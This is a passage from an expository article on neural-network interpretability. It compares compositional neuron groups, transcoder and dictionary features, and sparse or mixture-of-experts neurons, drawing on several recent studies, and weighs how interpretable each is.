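If a concept consists of a few neurons firing together, the group could have the page. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for such groups directly. They recorded the neuron activations of an MLP layer on many tokens and arranged them in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token. They then searched for two smaller matrices with

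A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z describes a group by giving a weight to every neuron in it. The method sets all but the largest weights to zero. Y, which contains no negative numbers, records how strongly each group is present on each token, so it directly supplies the examples for a group's page.

In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these groups detected concepts about as well as public dictionary features and steered the models better. They also steered better than difference in means, a baseline that had beaten dictionary features in *AxBench*. The groups overlap in an orderly way. For example, those for the days of the week share a core of neurons, and each day also has its own neurons that promote that day or suppress others. A reader who opened the core neurons' pages one at a time would see only that they respond to days of the week.

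Shafran and colleagues worked with 100 to 400 groups per layer, while a Gemma Scope dictionary has at least 16,384 features. Concepts are harder to keep apart when there are many more of them, so the steering results may not hold for a catalogue large enough to browse.

### How the new results fit the old ones

Much of the apparent conflict between the 2026 findings and the earlier ones comes from differences in what each study compared. In Anthropic's 2023 study, an annotator could form no hypothesis about the median neuron. In the earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet, 82% of the sampled features had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3.

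The Sonnet features described the residual stream, so there was little reason to expect them to match single neurons in one layer. A transcoder only has to reproduce a single MLP layer, and copying that layer's neurons is an obvious way to do it. The two studies also weighted features differently. The 82% figure weights every feature equally, while the figure of about one half for late layers gives more weight to features that fire often. With equal weighting, about 93% of the transcoder features in the later layers of Gemma 3 4B are not neuron features either.

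The activation range explains another part of the difference. Anthropic's annotator scored examples from all levels of activation, and neurons still do worse than features across that full range. Most of the results that favour neurons come from strong activations. Transluce scored its descriptions mainly on top examples, and Shabalin and Piotrowski usually kept between 32 and 128 neurons per token. The circuits of Arora and colleagues are an exception because they use the neurons' full activations. But those experiments measured how many neurons a behaviour needs, and a neuron can be important to one answer while responding to several other things in other contexts.

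The one-layer model also had only 512 neurons for everything it represented, while Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 in each of its 34 layers. The one-layer model's MLP had to do work that larger models do in their early layers, such as recognising word sequences, and neurons in those early layers are still hard to interpret. The neurons now on Neuronpedia come from ten models, so how easy a neuron is to interpret may depend heavily on its model and layer.

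Korznikov and colleagues isolated the effect of the model's design by training small sparse and ordinary models on the same collection of children's stories. They had GPT-4o mini describe 100 neurons from each model, then tested whether it could use a description to tell texts that activate the neuron from texts that don't. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model, with 8 active neurons per layer, scored 0.866. An ordinary model that predicted text equally well scored 0.605, and an ordinary model with the same number of neurons scored 0.667. Limiting how many neurons can be active therefore helped much more than adding neurons, which helped a little.

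Bricken and colleagues had found polysemantic neurons even in models that allowed only one active neuron at a time, and had argued that the loss function favors some mixing of concepts within a neuron. An average of 0.866 is consistent with some mixing. Children's stories also contain far fewer concepts than ordinary web text, so fewer concepts have to share each neuron in this model.

Some large models, called mixture-of-experts models, already have a related design. Each of their MLP layers consists of many small blocks called experts, and only a few experts process any given token. Such a layer can have far more neurons than an ordinary one for the same amount of computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, on the test with word pairs, the best neurons in the experts of Gemma 4 26B matched the pair in 20.1% of cases. That is nearly as often as the Matryoshka features for Qwen 3 4B,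 and using the neurons doesn't require training a dictionary.
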